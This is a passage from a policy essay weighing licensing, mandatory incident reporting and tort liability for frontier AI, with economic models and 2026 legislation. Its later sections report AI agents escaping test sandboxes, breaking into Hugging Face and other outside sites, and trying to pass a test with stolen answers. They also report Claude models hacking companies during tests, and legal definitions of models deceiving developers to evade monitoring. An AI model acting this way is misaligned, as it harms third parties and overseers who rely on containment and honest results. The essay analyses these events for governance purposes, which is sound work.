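Some of this fits frontier AI. A model that speeds up medical research would create benefits that its developer never collects, which supports leniency. But Henry and colleagues assume that harm builds up while the product is on the market, and that the authority withdraws it after enough bad news. That describes fraud or faulty code much better than a pandemic, where the first bad news may be the catastrophe. They also assume that everyone can see the research results, so their theory doesn't cover the hidden pathogen test. The theory therefore makes a good case for leniency towards a hosted model whose likely harms are repairable, but a much weaker one for leniency towards published weights or a model that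 could help someone build a weapon.

### Compulsory tests, vetoes and licences

The U.S. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The invented company's $500 million release would cover the minimum fine for 500 days.

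The programme would attack each system's safeguards as a skilled adversary might and give the developer a formal report. However, the bill gives no one the power to refuse a release because of an alarming report. The invented company could cooperate fully, confirm that its model helps novices plan how to produce a pathogen, and still release the model on schedule. This is compulsory testing rather than licensing, although the department would also have to recommend to Congress, within 360 days, a permanent oversight system that includes licensing requirements.

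Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would create a duty of care and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions.

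A power to block is weaker than a licence because the model is still released if the government does nothing. Officials would have to learn of the danger before they could use the power, and the company would still have little reason to tell them. An insider's report would be more valuable under such a law than it is today, because officials could act on it. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval, comes closer to a true licence.

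Progress has been slow. In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote. By the end of that month, talks involving Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Also in September, opponents blocked a bill that would have given an AI Safety Board 45 days' access to new models. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus to refine and endorse AI safety bills (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

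Insiders helped put the subject on the agenda. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a burst of bipartisan proposals in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. But House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

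Many campaigners want more than insider protection. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment. They called these the minimum and listed whistleblower protection among the other measures that deserved attention.

### The June executive order

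Trump had set up a voluntary alternative on June 2, 2026, through the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after a classified assessment of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they may help choose. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the framework authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

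An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House called off a signing ceremony in May after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, but even the May draft ruled out compulsory approval.

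The order would do little about the hypothetical company's pathogen test, because the company could decline to take part and the assessment covers cyber abilities rather than biology. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the scheme to become harder to refuse as more companies join, and warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered, because the criteria are secret. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute feared that officials would use it to extend their control over AI.

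### The export licence for Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required one company, Anthropic, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two newly released models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

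The government did not publish the order at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, but other documents confirm that it exists. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says it arrived at 5:21 p.m. Four House members from both parties refer to the licence requirement and ask about its legal basis in a letter to the commerce secretary, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, answered questions about the order at a House hearing.

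The requirement lasted 18 days. In a letter on June 26, the department exempted a list of trusted organisations that wanted to use Mythos 5. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to the letter as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the requirement for both models in a further letter on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

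This was a licence in law, but it had few of the features that supporters of licensing want. It came after release, and the House members had to ask what evidence the department had used, how Anthropic could regain permission and who would decide. Kessler said no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The legal theory was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

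The information behind the order reportedly came from another American company, which told officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It added that the US government and British testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If Anthropic was right, the department shut down a widely used product over a weak finding; otherwise, weeks of testing before release had missed a serious flaw.

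Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute creates it and the process is transparent and fair. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for both mandatory testing and a blocking power in June. The voluntary scheme was becoming harder to refuse, as Ropes & Gray had expected. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the beginnings of government control over releases.

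### Objections and replies

Licensing delays safe models along with dangerous ones. If it delayed 20 releases a year by a month each, and each delay cost $500 million, the total would be $10 billion a year. If the only benefit were a lower risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, licensing would have to cut the annual probability by at least one percentage point to justify that cost. Deadlines and earlier review would reduce the delay. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports a suggestion to assess the most capable models within each company every quarter, which could also cover models in internal use. Mark and Scher consider approval a sound policy but worry that American agencies make rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

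An agency may also be captured by the companies it regulates. The lobbying before the May signing shows how much influence AI leaders can have, even over a voluntary scheme. Agencies also come to depend on industry for expertise. Henry and colleagues note, for example, that American aviation regulators have delegated many tests to manufacturers. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision would help outsiders notice capture. But days after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

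Licensing might entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety cases more easily than newcomers can. Belfield replies that, if costs keep rising as they have, only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training anyway. A high computing threshold would exempt small developers, and compliance would add little to the costs of larger ones. This reply is weaker if newcomers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, because the licensing authority would then want to lower the threshold. Ropes & Gray raise the more immediate concern that companies chosen as trusted partners may get the most capable models before their competitors.

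American developers might argue that publishing a model is speech, and that requiring a licence first is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. In the 1990s a federal district court accepted that encryption software was speech, though the case set no binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if it protects more, they expect courts to permit licensing with proper procedural safeguards, and to be much more hostile to a law that classified AI research as secret. An agency would still need a new statute from Congress, because courts are reluctant to find such important powers in old ones.

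Another objection is that an American licence does not bind a developer in China, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, because its weights are already public. Refusing a licence to the invented company would achieve little if an equally dangerous model were free to download. Licensing is therefore most useful for models with a dangerous ability that no available model has. The four House members asked the Commerce Department whether open-weight models had the same abilities as Anthropic's. Belfield also proposes an international agreement under which only countries with approved AI regulation could import advanced chips. That could slow the training of future foreign models if enough chip-making countries joined.

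Finally, "a model" is hard to define, because companies update their models often and users can combine several into a system that does more than any of them alone. A computing threshold is easy to apply but only loosely related to danger. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, and changing it would take a vote of Congress. A bill from Senator Warner's office (July 2026) would instead cover any model, or combination of models, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. This definition is closer to the real concern, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it applies, and a company that avoids testing could claim that its model is exempt. A law could use computing power to decide which models need basic tests, and the results to decide which need full approval, but it would still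 miss a dangerous model trained with less computing than the threshold.

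## The case for requiring companies to report

Mandatory reporting restricts a company less than licensing does, because the company still decides when to release its model. At the invented company, no employee would have to risk their career to disclose the pathogen test, because the company itself would have to report it. The report could also cover more than any one employee knows. For example, the twelve people who know about the test may not know about a weak filter that another team found last month.

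One reason to require reports is that frontier AI does not meet the conditions economists have identified under which companies would report voluntarily. When those conditions hold, outsiders assume the worst about a silent company, so every company has a reason to report without a law.

### Why silence reveals so little

The unravelling argument originated in two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. The argument assumes that a company can prove what it discloses and that everyone knows the company has the information.

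Suppose an insurer covers harm from AI models and charges each developer its model's expected harm, which is equally likely to be $10 million, $40 million or $100 million. The insurer knows that every developer has tested its model. If no developer disclosed its results, the insurer would charge them all the average, $50 million. A developer with a low-risk model would do better to disclose its results and pay $10 million. The insurer would then know that every developer that hadn't disclosed had a medium-risk or high-risk model, and would charge those developers $70 million. Developers with medium-risk models would now disclose too, and pay $40 million. Only those with high-risk models would have nothing to gain from disclosure, and the insurer would charge them $100 million whether or not they disclosed.

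Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that everyone knows the company is informed. Suppose half of the developers have never tested their models, and none of them can prove it. Of every six developers, three have no results, one has a low result, one has a medium result and one has a high result. The developer with the high result can now stay silent, because the insurer can't distinguish it from the three that never tested. The average expected harm across these four is $62.5 million, so that is what the insurer charges, and the developer of the most dangerous model saves $37.5 million. If only one developer in ten had never tested, hiding a high result would still save $12.5 million.

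The public faces Dye's problem with AI incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the others might have had no such incidents, hidden some or failed to notice them. Meta disclosed incidents of its own within weeks.

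### When it pays to report

A legal duty to report changes a company's calculation by penalising silence. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed such duties in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Let r be the penalty a company pays if it reports a violation, f the penalty if it stays silent and the authority finds out, and p the chance that the authority finds out. A company that cares only about money reports when r is less than p × f.

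Kaplow and Shavell also show that the state can encourage reporting without weakening deterrence. A company with a 30% chance of being caught and fined $1 million expects to lose $300,000 by staying silent, so it will report itself if the penalty for doing so is $299,000. The expected penalty for breaking the rule falls by only $1,000, and the authority no longer has to investigate companies that report themselves.

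California's SB 53 caps the fine for failing to report an incident at $1 million, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. Nobody knows how often the state would discover an unreported incident, but if the chance is 30%, a company that stays silent faces an expected fine of $300,000. Reporting carries no fine in itself, but it may lead to an investigation, bad publicity and lawsuits. Suppose a report has a 5% chance of delaying the company's next release, at a cost of $20 million. Reporting then has an expected cost of $1 million, more than three times the expected fine for silence. The maximum fine would have to exceed $3.3 million before reporting became cheaper.

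A company has less reason to report an incident that also shows it broke its own published safety plan, because SB 53 allows a separate fine of up to $1 million for that breach. If it reports and receives the maximum fine for the breach, it pays $1 million, whereas staying silent carries a 30% chance of paying two such fines, an expected loss of $600,000. Kaplow and Shavell's remedy would be to fine a company that comes forward less than $600,000 for the breach. SB 53 allows this, since the fine depends on how serious the violation is, but it doesn't guarantee a lower fine for companies that report.

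Insiders can make it riskier for a company to stay silent. In the earlier example, legal protection raised to 46% the chance that at least one of the twelve employees would speak. If the authority has an independent 30% chance of finding out on its own, the total chance of discovery is 62%, and the expected fine for silence about a single incident rises to $620,000. A larger fine would increase the expected loss more. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, a 30% chance of the maximum fine is an expected loss of $90 million.

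### The reward for not knowing

A company cannot report a danger it has not found, whatever the penalty. The main objection to mandatory reporting is therefore Polinsky and Shavell's finding that compulsory disclosure can discourage testing.

Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a serious danger. Early discovery would save the company $40 million in repairs and lawsuits, so the test is worth $4 million on average and the company runs it. Now suppose the law makes the company report any danger it finds, and a report would cost it $50 million in delays. That reduces the average value of testing by $5 million. The company now expects to lose $3 million by running the test, so it skips the test, and any danger goes unreported and unfixed.

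*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. In the model, more investigation makes the company less likely to finish the product. As a real example of this conflict, the paper cites OpenAI, which promised a team working on long-term risks 20% of its computing power, did not deliver it and later disbanded the team.

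If the company in the economic model discovers how harmful its product is, everyone else learns this too. Otherwise, a regulator can investigate after the product reaches the market. The regulator cares about consumers but not about the company's profit. It can impose a fine only if it has proof of harm, though the law may let it ban a product without proof.

Figueroa and colleagues work out which rules would lead such a regulator to make the best decisions for society, then prove that under those rules the company does not investigate harm at all.

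To see why, suppose a product would earn its developer $1 billion and bring consumers another $1 billion in benefits, before counting harm. If the expected harm is $1.5 billion, the product is worth having on average, so a regulator following the best rules leaves it on the market unless someone proves that the harm is greater than $2 billion. If nobody learns more about the harm, the developer keeps its full $1 billion. Evidence could lead to a fine or a ban but could never raise the profit, so the developer has no reason to look for any.

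If the expected harm is instead $3 billion, the regulator bans the product unless someone shows that the harm is below $2 billion. The developer has little financial reason to investigate, because the best rules also set the fine equal to its entire profit, even if it proves that the product should stay on the market. The fine goes to consumers, and without it the regulator would have too little reason to find out whether a product was worth keeping.

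Lawmakers can restore the incentive when expected harm is large, but only by making the regulator's decisions worse. They let it ban products without proof, limit its budget for investigation and keep fines below the full profit. The developer then investigates to avoid a ban. In numerical examples with the same benefits of $1 billion each, this is worth doing when expected harm is about $1.65 billion or more, but not when it is $1.49 billion.

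In one version of these rules, which resembles licensing, the regulator does no investigating and bans every product whose harm is unknown, so the developer must do the research to earn anything. Figueroa and colleagues find that the developer then does more research than is best for society. Too much safety research is tolerable when the possible harm is a pandemic, so this part of the analysis favours requiring approval over requiring reports for the most dangerous models.

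The prediction that companies will do no research is too strong for frontier AI. The model covers products, such as asbestos, that their makers cannot easily modify after discovering a harm. Unlike an asbestos producer, an AI company that finds a danger can retrain its system or add a filter, which gives it a reason to test. The model also assumes that findings automatically become public. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that regulators would become more cautious if companies could hide findings, but they leave open whether that would lead to more research or less.

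Competition could make the problem worse. In another of their examples, a company without rivals devotes 47.5% of its resources to investigating harm. Two companies racing for the same market devote nothing to investigating harm if effort mostly decides who wins. If luck matters enough, each devotes about 29%, and the chance that at least one discovers the harm is slightly higher than with a single company. Frontier developers release models within weeks of one another and seem to believe that effort decides who leads, which is the worse case for safety research.

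### Requiring tests as well

The law could require companies to look for dangers as well as report them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, make this argument about models in internal use. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company gains by skipping them or doing them badly. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for the assessments. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem.

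A testing requirement would also let outsiders infer more from a developer's silence. Dye's developer can hide a bad result because outsiders think it may have no result. Once the law requires every developer to run a particular test, a missing result looks suspicious. But the penalty must be large enough to deter developers from skipping the test. In the example above, skipping saves the company $3 million, so a fine capped at $1 million would not change its decision even if the authority caught every offender.

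SB 53 is only a partial solution, because developers write their own safety plans. A company that promises demanding tests risks more fines than one that promises vaguely to "evaluate" its models. The law also requires quarterly summaries about internal deployment. According to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services, these cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, so a company that has done little assessment may have little to summarise. Charnock and colleagues write that neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules specifies what a company must disclose about its internal models.

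The EU's Code of Practice, which spells out the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, is more demanding about testing. Companies that sign it must evaluate their models and have independent outsiders evaluate them too. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release, enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with few safeguards. These conditions make it harder to pass off a deliberately weak test as a good one. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which leaves some room for companies to be too optimistic about their models' safety.

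Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that reports at regular intervals are better than reports tied to a release, because a company about to release a model is tempted to rush its tests. Regular reports would also cover models that the company never releases.

Even a full set of required tests would miss dangers nobody had thought to test for, as with the bicycle brakes in Polinsky and Shavell's example. Incident reports can help because a company can report something unexpected without having tested for it.

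### What companies must report now

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena note that the three laws define the term identically. An incident can qualify in any of four ways:

- a model escapes control and causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, materialises;
- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
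- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Kodama and Chen set out the deadlines in California and the EU, and the main differences in New York.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; the Commission can enforce it from August 2026 |
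| Reportable events | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Recipient | The Office of Emergency Services | The state | The European AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

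The EU code also requires more detail than the state laws. Those laws require little more than the date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. Under the code, a signatory must explain the root cause of an incident and the chain of events, send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and file a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant part of the code. Meta has not, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

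Reports in California go to the state rather than the public. The Office of Emergency Services sends its own reports on incidents to the legislature and the governor. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, these must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These limits are reasonable, but they make it hard for an outsider to check whether companies are reporting at all.

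The pathogen test falls outside the definition of an incident because the model has not hurt anyone or deceived its developer. The invented company would still have some duties in California. Merken and Scarcella note that SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their assessments of risks such as help with bioweapons. But a summary published on the day of release would come too late to affect the decision to release the model, and the company would choose how to describe a small and disputed test.

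The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on June 25, 2026, would cover the test more directly. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. A dangerous capability would trigger a report even if no one had been injured. The department would decide which models the law covered and would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

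### How the incidents of 2026 became public

The state laws had an early test in the summer of 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. KQED found that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

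On July 20 OpenAI disclosed that, in a separate incident, an unreleased model had left its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The next day it announced that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. By the end of the month it had said that the agents had reached four more services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).

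Anthropic then reported that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. In late August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Meta had disclosed similar incidents and that none of them had triggered SB 53.

Journalists made the next set of incidents public. On September 4 Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language website in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), who advocate for whistleblowers, cite New York Times reports from September 23 and 25 of further incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replying to complaints about the delay: "We have not been as fast as we would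 have liked."

The state learned of the Hugging Face breach from the news or from voluntary contact, since SB 53 did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why it might not. The breach caused no injury, so only the clause on deception could apply. The agents had tried to complete a test with stolen answers, which may count as deceiving OpenAI. The exclusion for tests probably did not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, since the breach caused limited financial damage and was far from a disaster with 50 casualties.

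Arnold and Llerena object that an authority often needs a report before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or the risk had increased. They would require a short report whenever an event is unexpected, indicates advanced ability in a field such as biology or hacking, or exposes a security failure. The state could keep the narrow definition for more burdensome reports.

A broader duty might have alerted the state earlier. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. If it knew about the German website by the end of that month, a 15-day rule covering any unauthorised access by a model to an outside system would have required it to report to the state by mid-June, a month before Hugging Face announced its breach. But the deadline runs from the day of discovery, so the rule would not help when a company monitors its agents poorly. OpenAI did not recognise that its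 own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach until after Hugging Face had dealt with it.

The EU's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the incident better, but it also has a gap. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

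Voluntary disclosure also lets a company decide what outsiders may examine. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and they published a report in late August. Mission Local found that the investigation covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The investigators had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it had responded to the incident. OpenAI later dismissed a researcher who had been a contact for one of the evaluators.

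On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents during testing (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also says OpenAI then refused to give details and answered subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company had found. No court has ruled yet. If the state's figure is accurate, the incidents described in public so far are a small part of the total.

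OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is a good argument for a reporting duty. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that admits to an incident attracts lawsuits and hearings while a silent rival avoids both. Requiring every developer to report would reduce this disadvantage. That may help explain why OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

### Checking what companies write

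Some reports describe risks rather than events, and an authority may find these harder to judge. Anthropic publishes long risk reports about its own models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the August 2026 edition for revealing alarming facts that Anthropic had no duty to disclose. One was an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, meant to stop the models from helping with known chemical and biological weapons. A blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. A reporting duty could not have revealed the gap sooner, but a duty to have outsiders test the filters might have.

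The same report discussed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster research leaves less time to find and fix dangers in each new model. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in the February edition for overlooking the danger of a large acceleration in research before AI could do the research entirely by itself.

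METR wrote this version of its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so the objection applied even to the revised argument.

A company can miss a danger like this in good faith, and an authority that reads only the company's report might miss it too. SB 53 does not require companies to hire outside auditors, as Mission Local notes, so a thorough outside review depends on the company's cooperation. A reporting law could instead give the authority or an outside reviewer the right to see the data behind a risk report. The authority could read the sensitive parts in confidence, as long as it employed people who could understand them.

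## The case for liability

Under liability, the state can do much less checking of what companies report. A company that must pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to take any precaution worth its cost. The invented company might strengthen the filters, restrict biological questions to vetted laboratories or delay the release. It built the model, so it probably knows better than any official which of these would work.

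In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Weil (2024) makes the fullest case for relying on liability. Weil points out that developers create risks for people who never agreed to bear them. Economists usually recommend making whoever creates such a risk pay for it. Governments can do this for carbon emissions with a tax because they can measure the emissions. The danger of a new model is harder to measure, but Weil expects courts to be able to trace many AI harms to the system that caused them.

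Rules work well when everybody knows which precautions to require, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliable. Weil argues that a developer that must pay for accidents has a reason to keep looking for better methods after satisfying every rule.

Liability also doesn't depend on a computing threshold or a list of reportable incidents. Hugging Face could seek damages for the July 2026 breach even though SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. A lawsuit can uncover emails and test results that no reporting form required.

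### How much care the threat of a lawsuit buys

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) works out when this incentive is strong enough. A firm spends x on care, and an accident causes harm h. More care lowers p(x), the chance of an accident, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the last. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)·h, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

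The firm considers only what it expects to pay. Victims sue with probability q, which may be well below one if the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. A firm with assets y also cannot pay more than y, however much harm it does. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, this is the same as society's sum, and the firm takes the ideal amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little.

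To see how large the gap can be, suppose an AI company with assets of $100 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and has a 50% chance of being sued if it does. If it spends nothing on care, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Each $1 billion spent on care removes about 63% of the remaining risk, so the chance of catastrophe after spending x billion dollars is p(x) = 0.1e^(−x).

If x is spending on care in billions of dollars, the total cost to society, including expected harm, is x + 100e^(−x). More care is worthwhile until an extra dollar of it prevents only a dollar of expected harm, at x = ln 100, or about $4.6 billion. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.1%. But the company expects a catastrophe to cost it half of $100 billion rather than $1 trillion, so it minimises x + 5e^(−x) and spends only ln 5, or about $1.6 billion, which leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe. It therefore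 spends $3 billion less on care than is best for society, which raises expected harm by $19 billion.

| | Spending on care | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | 10% |
| Assets of $100 billion, 50% chance of a lawsuit | $1.6 billion | 2% |
| Assets of $100 billion, certain lawsuit | $2.3 billion | 1% |
| Assets of $1 trillion, 50% chance of a lawsuit | $3.9 billion | 0.2% |
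| Ideal care | $4.6 billion | 0.1% |

Even this weak form of liability removes four-fifths of the risk. If an insider's evidence made a lawsuit certain, the remaining risk would fall by half. The company would still accept ten times the ideal level of risk, because it could not pay for most of the harm.

The same limit distorts the decision to release a model. Because this company expects to pay only $50 billion for a catastrophe, a release worth $500 million is profitable for it if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. If the company's profit were the only benefit, the release would be worthwhile for society only if that chance were below 0.05%.

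### Can AI companies pay?

Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay what a court might award against it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence of this problem from studies of environmental accidents, and evidence from drilling companies that compulsory insurance can reduce it.

Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Trout thought it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion award would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. But the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, according to an estimate in Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, and no AI company could pay for an engineered pandemic on that scale. Liability therefore gives the largest developers a serious incentive to prevent a multibillion-dollar cyberattack,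 but a much weaker one to prevent the worst catastrophes.

### Liability, regulation or both

In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

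Liability costs less to run, because courts need to act only after harm occurs, while a regulator must check everyone. It also has an advantage when companies know more than officials, as they usually do about their own models. But officials may know more about some dangers. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a terrorist group is looking for help with a particular pathogen but be unable to tell the developer. Shavell extends his model to cover this possibility and finds that regulation can do better when firms badly underestimate a risk that the regulator understands.

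The other two considerations favour regulating catastrophic risks, because a developer might be unable to pay for the harm or might never be sued. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard of care for all of them, based on the average. That standard is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

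If every firm can pay in full for the harm it causes and is sure to face a lawsuit, liability alone is best. If the threat of a lawsuit is weaker but still leads some firms to exceed the regulator's standard, combining liability with regulation is best, and the regulator can then lower the standard. The more dangerous firms will exceed it anyway for fear of lawsuits, and the safer ones will no longer waste money on unneeded precautions. If the threat is so weak that no firm would exceed the standard, regulation alone is best.

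Shavell illustrates this with firms that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. If every firm has assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, the best policy combines liability with a standard of only $70. Most firms then spend more than the standard requires. If assets are $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is 50%, the best standard is again $86.12, and adding liability makes no difference.

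The AI company in the trillion-dollar example is in this last position, because the threat of a lawsuit leads it to spend only $1.6 billion, and any sensible standard would require more. The model therefore supports regulation for the worst catastrophes, with liability added for harms that companies can pay for. But it treats care as a single quantity that the regulator can specify. In practice, required tests omit some dangers, and liability would give a company at least some reason to look for those dangers.

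### When the legal standard is unclear

Firms in Shavell's model pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, a rule called strict liability. In the United States, people harmed by AI would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A developer may not know what a court will consider reasonable until after an accident.

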